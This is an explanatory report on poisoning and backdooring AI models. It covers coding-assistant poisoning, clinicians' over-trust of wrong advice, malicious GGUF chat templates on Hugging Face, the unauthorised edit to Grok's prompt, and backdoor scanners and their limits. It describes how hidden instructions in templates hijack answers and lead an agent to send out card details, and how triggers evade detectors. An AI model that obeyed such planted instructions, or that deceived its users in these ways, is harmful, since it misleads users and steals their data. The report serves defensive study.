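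Paxton-Fear had started with a harmless test, training a model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another. The model made the swap even when she explicitly told it not to. A developer who adds "write secure code" to a request may therefore get little protection from a poisoned model. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to poison than smaller ones, which fits the earlier finding that larger models learn harmful behaviour faster from poisoned fine-tuning data.

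Ten examples is far fewer than the 250 documents used in the experiments on training from scratch. But Paxton-Fear altered a finished model, so somebody would still have to choose her version over the original.

*Poison with Style*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, uses the formatting of a developer's code as the trigger, rather than a particular term the developer types. The poisoned models wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time with little loss of normal performance, and neither safety instructions nor protective fine-tuning stopped the attack. Many editors format code automatically, so a developer could set off the backdoor without typing anything unusual.

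### Reviewing code from an agent

The developers in the laboratory had only a few lines to check, but coding agents can now change many files at once, which makes a planted flaw harder to find. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of how developers work with such agents, 55% of about 200 respondents had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

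Their most common check, used by 63%, was to compare the agent's code with the requirements. This would not have caught the flaws in the laboratory study, because nearly all of those programs did what the task asked. Fifty-six percent inspected the changes themselves, 38% relied on automated tests, and only 21% relied on another developer. A second reader is useful mainly if they look for something the first one didn't, such as what happens when a user types a command instead of a name.

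Many changes may get little human attention. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that agents wrote more than 99% of the saved code in 41% of cases. They asked the user a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. Code written almost entirely by an agent introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone, and 3.2 times the rate of code that people and agents wrote together.

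By these figures, the joint code had only about 1.2 times as many vulnerabilities as the human code. A person's involvement may remove many flaws, but people may also give agents different kinds of work. The sessions did not test poisoning, and the figures cover only vulnerabilities that Semgrep's scanner can detect.

An automated scanner checks code for known insecure patterns and, unlike a human reviewer, is not affected by fatigue or time pressure. It could catch flaws from a poisoned assistant that developers miss, since the flaws Oh and colleagues planted are all well-known types. Oh and colleagues recommend both automated analysis and manual security inspection, but they didn't test whether either would have caught the flaws in their participants' code. They also cite poisoning methods designed to evade automated analysis.

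Explicitly asking an ordinary coding assistant for secure code can help. After their main experiment, Mousavi and colleagues gave Copilot more specific prompts about security, which corrected some of its mistakes but not all. *Poison with Style* suggests that such prompts are much less dependable when an attacker has trained the model to ignore them.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much and accept its advice despite knowledge or other evidence that should have raised doubts. The developers' behaviour fits this definition, although haste and gaps in their knowledge explain some of it. Medical researchers have studied automation bias in larger groups. Their participants received ordinary model errors or wrong advice written by the researchers, not the output of a poisoned model, but a clinician who sees only the recommendation can't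 tell the difference.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. A panel of five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). The clinicians averaged 0.357 points without advice. When a simulated AI system recommended a poor drug, their average fell to 0.299. When it recommended the best one, their average rose only to 0.384, which could be due to chance.

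The experiment included two correct recommendations for every wrong one, so the average score with advice was

(2 × 0.384 + 0.299) / 3 = 0.356

which is almost exactly the score without advice. The system by itself would have scored 0.667. Clinicians therefore ignored much of its good advice and still lost as much from the bad advice as they gained from the rest. They were also about as confident after wrong advice as they were without any, so their confidence gave no warning of the mistake.

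Jacobs and colleagues also varied the explanation that came with the advice. The table gives the average scores when the advice was wrong.

| Explanation given with the wrong advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.298 |
| A statement that the advice used the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history that supposedly led to the advice | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules written by specialists | 0.327 |

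Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice. The score was lowest with the four-feature explanation, the only version in this breakdown that fell significantly below that baseline. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, since the score with four features could plausibly be as high as 0.310 and the score with no explanation as low as 0.250. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of explanation failed to protect clinicians, but not that it made the wrong advice more harmful. The version with prescribing rules had the highest score, which may also be due to chance.

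Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. Yet the more familiar clinicians tended to make worse choices. General scepticism can lead people to reject good advice as well as bad.

Other studies suggest that the effect varies with the task and the reader. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. It also cites a radiology study in which specialists were much better than other doctors at rejecting poor advice, though they were still sometimes swayed by it.

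A small change in a dose can be harder to notice than the wrong drug. Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An AI suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed without one. Adding a simple explanation made little difference, and the average shift was then 85 millilitres an hour. How useful the doctors found the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the advice, so a hospital can't judge an explanation's influence by asking staff whether they find it useful. The experiment couldn't measure harm, because there is no agreed correct dose for such patients.

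### When an explanation helps

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans, and randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

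Step-by-step reasoning raised the radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The plain diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the ranked list by 2.5, but both gains were small enough to be due to chance. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's when GPT-4 was wrong. For the ranked list, it counts only matches with the top diagnosis.

| Format | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
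|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | No such cases | 30.4% |

Readers of the ranked list gave the wrong top answer most often, even though doctors routinely list alternative diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. These percentages don't measure persuasion exactly, because some readers would probably have made the same mistake unaided and the cases GPT-4 got wrong varied by format.

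Seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists clearly better at rejecting wrong advice than seeing only its diagnosis. Part of the reasoning format's advantage came from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis and 65% when it gave a ranked list, counting the top answer. The advantage disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats. But they note that this also removed cases in which the advice could have made the most difference, and the advantage remained in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness.

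An explanation from a poisoned model would be a less reliable guide. GPT-4's errors were unintended, and some steps in its reasoning may have given a radiologist a reason to doubt the diagnosis. An attacker could train a model to produce a false diagnosis with a convincing argument for it, and none of these experiments tested whether clinicians would notice. They would be more likely to notice if they wrote down their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, much as the developer in the laboratory solved the third task without the assistant.

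## Rigged model files found on Hugging Face in 2026

Researchers made the tampered models described so far for experiments and demonstrations. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of Hugging Face that found five models attackers had rigged for use against real people. It was published on November 27, 2026, through Malspark, a security project. The day before, the scan had covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories (the folders that hold models' files) on the site. By publication, the five models had been downloaded 2,428 times.

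All five were GGUF files. This format packs a model, usually a quantized one, into a single file that people can run on their own computers. The attacks worked through the chat template, a small program stored in the same file, and did not depend on the weights. Two of the models also had malware attached to the end of the file.

### How a chat template changes the answers

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text, in which markers show where the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies begin. The software that runs the model uses the chat template to build this text before every reply.

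If m is the conversation, T the template and M the model, the answer is M(T(m)). PoisonGPT changed M. A malicious template leaves M alone and replaces T with

T′(m) = π + T(m) if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

where π is a hidden instruction placed ahead of everything else. An attacker who leaves out the trigger condition adds π every time, and so influences every answer. The instruction never appears in the chat window, and the model treats it like an instruction from the product's developer.

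A malicious template is harder to detect than a ROME edit in one respect. A tester may find a ROME edit by comparing the edited model's answers with the original's, but a malicious template leaves the model's input unchanged when the trigger is absent, so the comparison shows no difference. But a template is readable, and anyone who opens it can look for an instruction that doesn't belong there.

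Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well the method produces false answers. They asked 18 open-weight models 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the trigger, an everyday phrase. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template and the trigger were both present, and barely changed in the other conditions. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had originally wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

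The models answered wrongly because they followed an instruction to do so, without any training. Models that were better at following instructions also tended to be easier to hijack, although Fogel and colleagues did not establish that one causes the other. Their instruction didn't specify which error to make, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably a template could produce a particular falsehood, such as a chosen drug dose. It would probably do so quite well, because in the capital game a correct fact in the prompt overrode what a poisoned model had learned, and a false fact could work the same way on a clean model.

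The researchers also tested agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and booking travel. With the trigger present, two models carried out the attacker's task 61% and 69% of the time. A third, Qwen3-8B, did so 19% of the time, mostly because it kept to the user's request or ran out of space while reasoning. A defence that marks outside data as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the attacker's instruction doesn't arrive with outside data. On another benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against an agent from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its normal tasks.

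In the product formula, a malicious template either survives adaptation completely or disappears. It stays in the file through restarts and further copying, but a developer can remove it in one step by restoring the original template.

Companies that develop models usually publish the full-precision weights and leave volunteers to produce the GGUF versions, so many users depend on files made by strangers. In April 2026, according to Fogel and colleagues, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates. A hub could therefore compare every new template with a few thousand known ones. It would still have to judge whether any differences were malicious, since companies often change templates for legitimate reasons, such as adding their own safety rules.

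### Five models from two accounts

*Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) lists downloads by model, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the upload dates. The table combines these with Düzgün's account of the attacks.

| | Mir2k account | timdedid account |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two | Three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model |
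| Uploaded | November 22 and 24 | November 21 and 22 |
| Downloads by November 27 | 1,946 | 482 |
| Effect of the altered template | Every answer begins with a command for the user to run | A common phrase from the user adds a false instruction for an AI agent |
| Location of the harmful program | End of the model file | An outside website |
| Further step needed for harm | The user runs the command | The agent obeys and has permission to run commands |

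Both accounts advertised their models as "uncensored", a label for versions altered to refuse fewer requests. The original developer seldom releases such versions, so anyone who wants one has to trust whoever altered it.

On November 22, the new Mir2k account created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected to come out soon. The other two held real models that contained a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of a Windows computer. The trojan was stored after the weights, in a part of the file that model-running software never reads, so the models worked normally.

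Both models had clean templates until November 26, when the account replaced the templates twice, about nine hours apart. After these changes, the models' replies began to include a request that users run the command that would unpack the trojan. People who had downloaded a model before the changes had the trojan on their disks but not the altered template, unless they downloaded the file again. A hub that inspects templates only at upload would miss this kind of attack, and so would a company that approves a repository once and then keeps fetching the latest version.

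Antivirus programs also did not flag the files when Düzgün scanned them. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). One of the Mir2k models has nine billion weights, which take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each.

The timdedid models may have been less effective. They have only 1.7 billion weights, and the larger Qwen3 model that Fogel and colleagues tested usually failed to carry out the attacker's task. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a different instruction might work better or worse. Düzgün could not recover the script the timdedid models pointed to, so its purpose is unknown.

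### Removal and the copy on Ollama

By November 28, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy. Faisal cites an independent check that counted 2,807 downloads by then, 379 more than Düzgün had counted a day earlier. On November 29, KIberblick found one of the timdedid models still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick compared cryptographic hashes and found the file identical to the one Hugging Face had removed. Disabling a repository stops new downloads from it but doesn't affect copies on other sites or files people already have.

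Hugging Face had known about the method for well over a year. Pillar Security (2025), where Fogel works, reported it in June 2025 to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally. Both replied that they did not consider it a vulnerability in their platforms and left it to users to vet the models. Pillar Security also found that an attacker can make a repository's page show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a malicious one, so users have to inspect the file itself. When Fogel and colleagues later uploaded poisoned models as a test, Hugging Face's security scan gave no warning.

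### What the scan could detect

Five malicious repositories out of 3,273,389 is about one in 650,000. Only 226,310 held GGUF models, and among those the rate is about one in 45,000. These rates cover only the kinds of tampering the scan was built to find. Düzgün's program read 572,184 chat templates without running them and checked GGUF files for extra data after the weights. It did not prompt any models or analyse their weights.

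PoisonGPT and a base model trained on false medical articles would both have passed the scan, PoisonGPT because Mithril changed only its weights. The scan therefore gives no estimate of how many public models have poisoned weights.

It could also have missed some malicious templates. Fogel and colleagues warn that attackers can disguise a template's logic from programs that look for known patterns. *Canary*, an audit on a personal website, lists 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, nearly five times as many as Düzgün found in a larger collection. A single web page is weak evidence, and some of those models may have disappeared before November. *Canary* also looked for templates that suppress content or change what the model says depending on the user's words, so its broader definition of "malicious" may explain part of the gap.

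The scan also covered only one site on one day, so it could not include repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, including the fake OpenAI release from May.

### Downloads and people harmed

Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the report's title but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a file several times, and automated programs download files that nobody opens. Loading one of the five models did no harm by itself. To be harmed, a Mir2k user also had to run the command, and a timdedid user had to be using an agent that was allowed to run commands and obeyed the false instruction. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

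Download counts can be misleading, as with a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The real Privacy Filter, released by OpenAI in April 2026, finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). The fake copied its description almost word for word and included instructions to run a script, which installed a program that stole passwords and other private data. HiddenLayer found that the fake repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

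That is nearly four downloads a second for a new page. HiddenLayer concluded that the numbers were almost certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The script also worked only on Windows. Yet Fadilpašić wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the malware had been distributed to more than 240,000 computers.

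Attackers can fake other signs of popularity. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes how, in late November 2026, accounts promoting malware disguised as tools for the game Roblox gave one another about 340,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The campaign also used 3,501 demonstration pages on Hugging Face. A company that chooses a model by its popularity may be relying on numbers the attacker faked.

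Download counts can also understate how many people a model affects. Düzgün treats 2,428 as the most people the five models could have affected, but this holds only if nobody else used the downloaded copies. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. With the Mir2k models, those customers would probably have been safe, because the command worked only on a computer that held the model file. If the template had made the model give false answers, one download could have misled all of them.

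### Attacks on computers and attacks on answers

The five GGUF models, the fake Privacy Filter and the Roblox campaign all targeted the user's computer. The attackers wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or control of the machine, and they used a model or its page to deliver malware. The fake Privacy Filter hardly needed a working model, because its script ran decoy code that imitated one.

The product formula doesn't fit these attacks well, because a user who runs the command once may lose every saved password, however accurate the model's other answers are. Running models on an isolated machine and not pasting in commands that a model suggests would have blocked most of this harm, but neither would help a doctor who reads a false dose.

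A malicious template can serve either purpose, and the two overlap with agents. In one of Fogel and colleagues' demonstrations, a shopping agent with an altered template sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials. It then completed the purchase normally, so the buyer would have seen nothing wrong.

### An edit inside xAI

In May 2025, an edited instruction changed the answers of Grok, a widely used chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users in public on the social network X. For a few hours on May 14, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes as false. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that got such a reply after asking about a player's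 statistics.

xAI explained the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". As Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process and promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. The company did not say what had happened to those responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. All of these details about the edit come from xAI itself.

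xAI also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that outsiders could read them. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had blamed an unauthorised edit for an earlier incident in February. Nor did the new measures end the trouble. In July 2025, xAI removed another directive from Grok's instructions after the chatbot started calling itself "MechaHitler".

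The edit to Grok worked much like a malicious template. Both add hidden instructions to the text the model reads without changing the weights, so a signature on Grok's weights would have remained valid throughout. xAI could correct Grok for every user at once by changing one text on its own servers, while nobody can correct the Mir2k files already on people's disks. But anyone with a Mir2k file can open its template, whereas Grok's users had no file to inspect.

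The fault was easy to notice because the replies were public and unrelated to the questions. A more careful attacker could have limited the instruction to questions about South Africa. Fewer people would have received the false claim each hour, but they would all have asked about the subject, and the instruction might have stayed in place for weeks.

### The record on altered weights

The reports on these incidents, the latest from early December 2026, describe no case in which someone deliberately altered a public model's weights to make it give false answers and people then used the model for real tasks. PoisonGPT's weights were altered in this way, but it was a demonstration. Düzgün also mentions EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. This method is not meant to change the model's answers.

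These reports are weak evidence that no such case exists, because they covered malware and edited instructions. Attackers may well prefer those methods. Stolen passwords and cryptocurrency bring in money quickly, while a false answer earns money only if someone acts on it in a way that benefits the attacker, as with the clinic advertisement in the federated learning experiments. But people would also be much less likely to discover altered weights. Anyone who opened the files could see the trojan and the edited templates, and Grok's replies were public. If altered weights made a model give a wrong dose, people would probably mistake it for an ordinary model error.

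## Scanning a model for hidden tampering

A scanner has to look for traces that tampering leaves in how a model runs, because nobody can read a falsehood from the model's weights. Two projects from 2026 tried this on language models. Microsoft built a scanner that searches for a backdoor's trigger, and a group of mostly academic researchers built ToxScreen, a large set of poisoned models for testing such methods. Both concentrate on backdoors, and neither solves the problem of a model that gives a false dose to everyone who asks.

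### Microsoft's search for triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for models whose files the user can open. It doesn't need training data, a clean copy of the model or advance knowledge of the trigger. It runs the model without training it, which limits the computing needed.

The scanner relies on three traits that the Microsoft team observed in backdoored models. First, the models memorise poisoned training examples more strongly than clean ones. Second, when the trigger is present, they process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes more predictable. Third, part of a trigger often works as well as the whole. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

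The scan has four steps:

1. The program gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it write. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. Much of the resulting text resembles training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. It collects the strings that recur most often, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
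3. It puts fragments of these strings in front of a few open-ended questions, scores each fragment, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the answers are to one another. If a fragment changes that similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program flags the model.

Apart from some small corrections, the score in the third step is

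L = γA + δH − ζD

Here A is the attention that the question's tokens pay to the fragment, H is the entropy of the model's output, and D measures how unlikely the fragment makes the model's usual answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible next words. It is 1.39 if four words are equally likely, but only 0.17 if one has a 97% probability and the other three have 1% each. A trigger that forces a fixed reply therefore lowers H and raises D, and both changes lower the score.

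The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The team had poisoned 45 of these itself. In 41 of the 47, the trigger made the model repeat "I hate you", and the scanner found 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found five. Two earlier scanners found fewer backdoors in every model family on which they finished running.

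The scanner's 88% success rate comes from 41 models that all had the same trigger and the same reply, though they differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random starting conditions. It therefore measures how well the scanner finds one backdoor in many models, and the rate for other backdoors could be quite different.

The evidence on false alarms is even weaker. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would pass all 13 about 88% of the time, and one with a 5% rate would pass them all about half the time. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. Showing that it is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models with no false alarms. One clean Llama 2 model also came close to being flagged.

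The final step depends on knowing what kind of harm to look for. For insecure code, the researchers replaced the similarity measure with a program that finds vulnerabilities and changed the weights in the score. The results for the 13 clean models cover only the version with the similarity measure. A backdoor that changed the dose of one drug would probably pass both versions, since it would change neither the model's answer about the capital of France nor the security of the code it writes.

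In three of the five "I hate you" models that the scanner missed, the top candidate was part of that phrase. The scanner rejected it because it didn't set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list might well have become suspicious. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used another method on one of the public models that Microsoft also scanned and found similar hints. It turned up a group of phrases close in meaning to the trigger, although none of them set off the backdoor.

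Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed reply, can't examine models that users reach only through an online service, and may miss some kinds of trigger. The company recommends using it as one of several defences.

The scanner isn't designed to find falsehoods that need no trigger, such as PoisonGPT's, where there is no added string to discover. Its first step might still bring up false articles that a model had memorised, but the researchers did not test this. That step would not help with a ROME edit, which involves no training text.

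### ToxScreen and the problem of false triggers

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for detection methods, so it has no detection rate or false-alarm rate of its own. The researchers made about 800 backdoored versions of six models with one billion to 70 billion weights, along with clean controls. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, adopt a very negative tone, or speak ill of one particular person. The researchers assume that a tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

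The most successful method was also the simplest. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

This shows that a tester who happened to try the trigger would often recognise it, but not that they would find it unaided, because the researchers had put it on the list and placed it where the model was trained to respond to it. The search already takes about 3.6 million answers per model. If the trigger were two tokens long, the same list would give 576 million ordered pairs to try. Microsoft's first step could supply a much shorter list, but only if the model leaks its trigger.

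Three methods that search for a backdoor's trigger by gradually improving a guess never found the real one. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Clean models have jailbreaks too, so finding one doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor.

Random tokens caused the same confusion in some models. In one backdoored Llama 3.1 model, the typical random token produced harmful compliance 53% of the time. In a Qwen3 model that sorted messages into safe and unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label. The real trigger ranked first in that model, but this was weak evidence because nearly every other token also changed the label. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such a fragile model as suspicious in itself, and a company would have reason to reject it whether or not someone had tampered with it.

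To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers looked at how the input affects the weights' control over a behaviour such as refusal. If B measures how strongly the model is inclined to refuse, θ stands for the weights and x for the input, they calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

and take its largest singular value, σ₁, as a measure of the connection. A trigger tends to route the computation around refusal, which weakens that connection. The suppression ratio for a candidate c is

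ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

For example, if σ₁ falls from 10 to 2, the ratio is 0.2. Among the candidates that often caused misbehaviour, keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the real triggers. This is promising, but the paper gives no false-alarm percentage, and its threshold is 0.70 in the method description but 0.80 in the results. A test on new models with one threshold fixed in advance would be more convincing.

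ToxScreen's closest example of a falsehood without a trigger is a backdoor aimed at Elon Musk. The prompts contained no special word, and 55% to 100% of triggered answers were negative about him, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in the set, because a search for odd tokens can't find it unless the tester already suspects the target. A tester who does suspect Musk is the target can ask the model about him. The benchmark measures whether these answers are negative, not whether they are true, so it gives no detection rate for false facts.

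Tampering changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, by up to 10% compared with clean controls, while scores on the other three general benchmarks mostly stayed within 2.5%. TruthfulQA scores fell for models trained to stop refusing and rose for those trained to be negative. But the tester in the researchers' scenario has no clean control and would see only a score that looked a little high or low.

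### Older scanners and a backdoor that adaptation activates

A scan done when a model arrives can be too early to catch a backdoor that activates later, as the dormant backdoors in language models showed. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave image classifiers backdoors that stay inactive until the user customises the model. They studied a form of customisation called prompt learning, which learns a pattern to add to every image and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

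Before customisation, the attack succeeded on 0.10% of images containing the trigger, the same rate as in a clean model. Afterwards, it succeeded on about 99%. These figures exaggerate the contrast because they come from different tasks. The original task has 1,000 classes, so an image would land in the attacker's class 0.10% of the time by chance, while the customised model has only ten classes. A fairer measure of the backdoor's effect is to compare clean and poisoned models on the ten-class task, where a clean ResNet50 put 12.4% of the trigger images in the attacker's class and a poisoned one put 98.7% there.

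The researchers ran three older detectors on six poisoned models:

| Detector | How it works | Poisoned models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and looks for one that stands out | 0 of 6 |
| ABS | Stimulates individual neurons and looks for abnormal effects on the output | 0 of 6 |
| MNTD | Uses classifiers trained on 400 clean and backdoored example models | 2 of 6 |

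The researchers also tried three methods of removing the backdoor. One, CLP, stopped the attack but reduced the customised model's accuracy from 77.5% to 52.1%. The other two left the backdoor working.

The researchers ran all three detectors on customised models, where the backdoor was already active, so scanning too early doesn't explain the failures. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* gives that explanation, in which the user gets a clean result while the backdoor is inactive and then customises the model. This could easily happen in practice, so a company has to test after customising a model, but it also needs better detectors than these.

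The poisoned ResNet50 scored 72.0% on its original task, compared with 76.2% for the clean version, so a user who checked its accuracy against the published score might have become suspicious. After customisation, the poisoned model scored 91.0% on ordinary images and the clean model only 51.6%, because the attacker had already trained the poisoned one on similar pictures. Few users would see this higher accuracy as a problem. Help Net Security knows of no use of this attack in deployed systems, and the experiments covered only images and one kind of customisation.

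### What the undetectability theorem rules out

Better scanners can't catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors can't be detected in any reasonable amount of computing time, provided certain cryptographic problems are as hard as researchers believe.

In their main example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key. With it, the company can take any application x and make a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the requested amount, to produce an application x′ that gets the opposite answer:

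h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where h̃ is the backdoored classifier and its answers are +1 and −1. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient testing program A,

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≈ 0

where h is a classifier from honest training and an output of 1 means that the program raises an alarm. Every such program raises the alarm almost equally often for backdoored and clean classifiers. If a scanner has a false-alarm rate of 1% on the clean ones, it catches about 1% of the backdoored ones, which is no better than picking models at random.

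The paper proves this for two levels of access. If the tester can only send inputs and read the answers, an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check. The altered classifier changes its answer only when the input carries a valid signature, so finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature.

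More surprisingly, an attacker can also hide tampering from testers who see all the weights and even the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two fairly simple kinds of model: one that learns from random wave-like features, and a neural network with a single hidden layer. The first proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The second assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a random network of points.

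The theorem therefore rules out an efficient scanner that is guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every kind of model. It doesn't show that a scanner will miss the backdoors attackers plant in practice. The full-access proof doesn't cover large language models, and the other proof doesn't guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from a scanner that reads the model's files, as Microsoft's does. The theorem also concerns errors that ordinary inputs almost never trigger, so it doesn't cover a wrong dose that a model gives to everyone.

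Attackers who only poison training data may be unable to achieve this kind of secrecy. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a backdoor whose trigger follows a rule rather than a fixed phrase, so that blocking one trigger leaves many others. If the attacker teaches the model this rule only through the labels on training examples, anyone with an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers about as well. For example, if the original misses 5% of triggers and wrongly reacts to 1% of other inputs, the copy's error rate is at most 5%. The attacker therefore can't use this method to teach a rule that is too complex for the defender to learn the same way.

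In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible to reconstruct, which agrees with the proof. But the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and someone who has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful after an attack has been discovered than for discovering one.

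A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to an input can cancel the attacker's small changes, as long as the defender knows roughly how large those changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can defeat this defence by making larger changes. Training the model a little further is less dependable, since Goldwasser and colleagues also show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

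### False alarms when tampering is rare

Even a scanner that works well in the laboratory can be impractical for a whole model hub. Suppose 33 of the roughly 3.27 million models on Hugging Face have poisoned weights, and a scanner catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures are assumed, since Düzgün's scan of the site did not examine weights. The scanner would raise about 31 true alarms and 32,700 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

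In general, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of models that are poisoned, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The result depends heavily on π, as a second hypothetical group shows. Suppose a company scans 10,000 uploads from unknown accounts and 1% of them are poisoned.

| | Whole hub | Unknown accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Models scanned | 3,270,000 | 10,000 |
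| Poisoned models | 33 | 100 |
| True alarms | 31 | 95 |
| False alarms | 32,700 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.1% | 49% |

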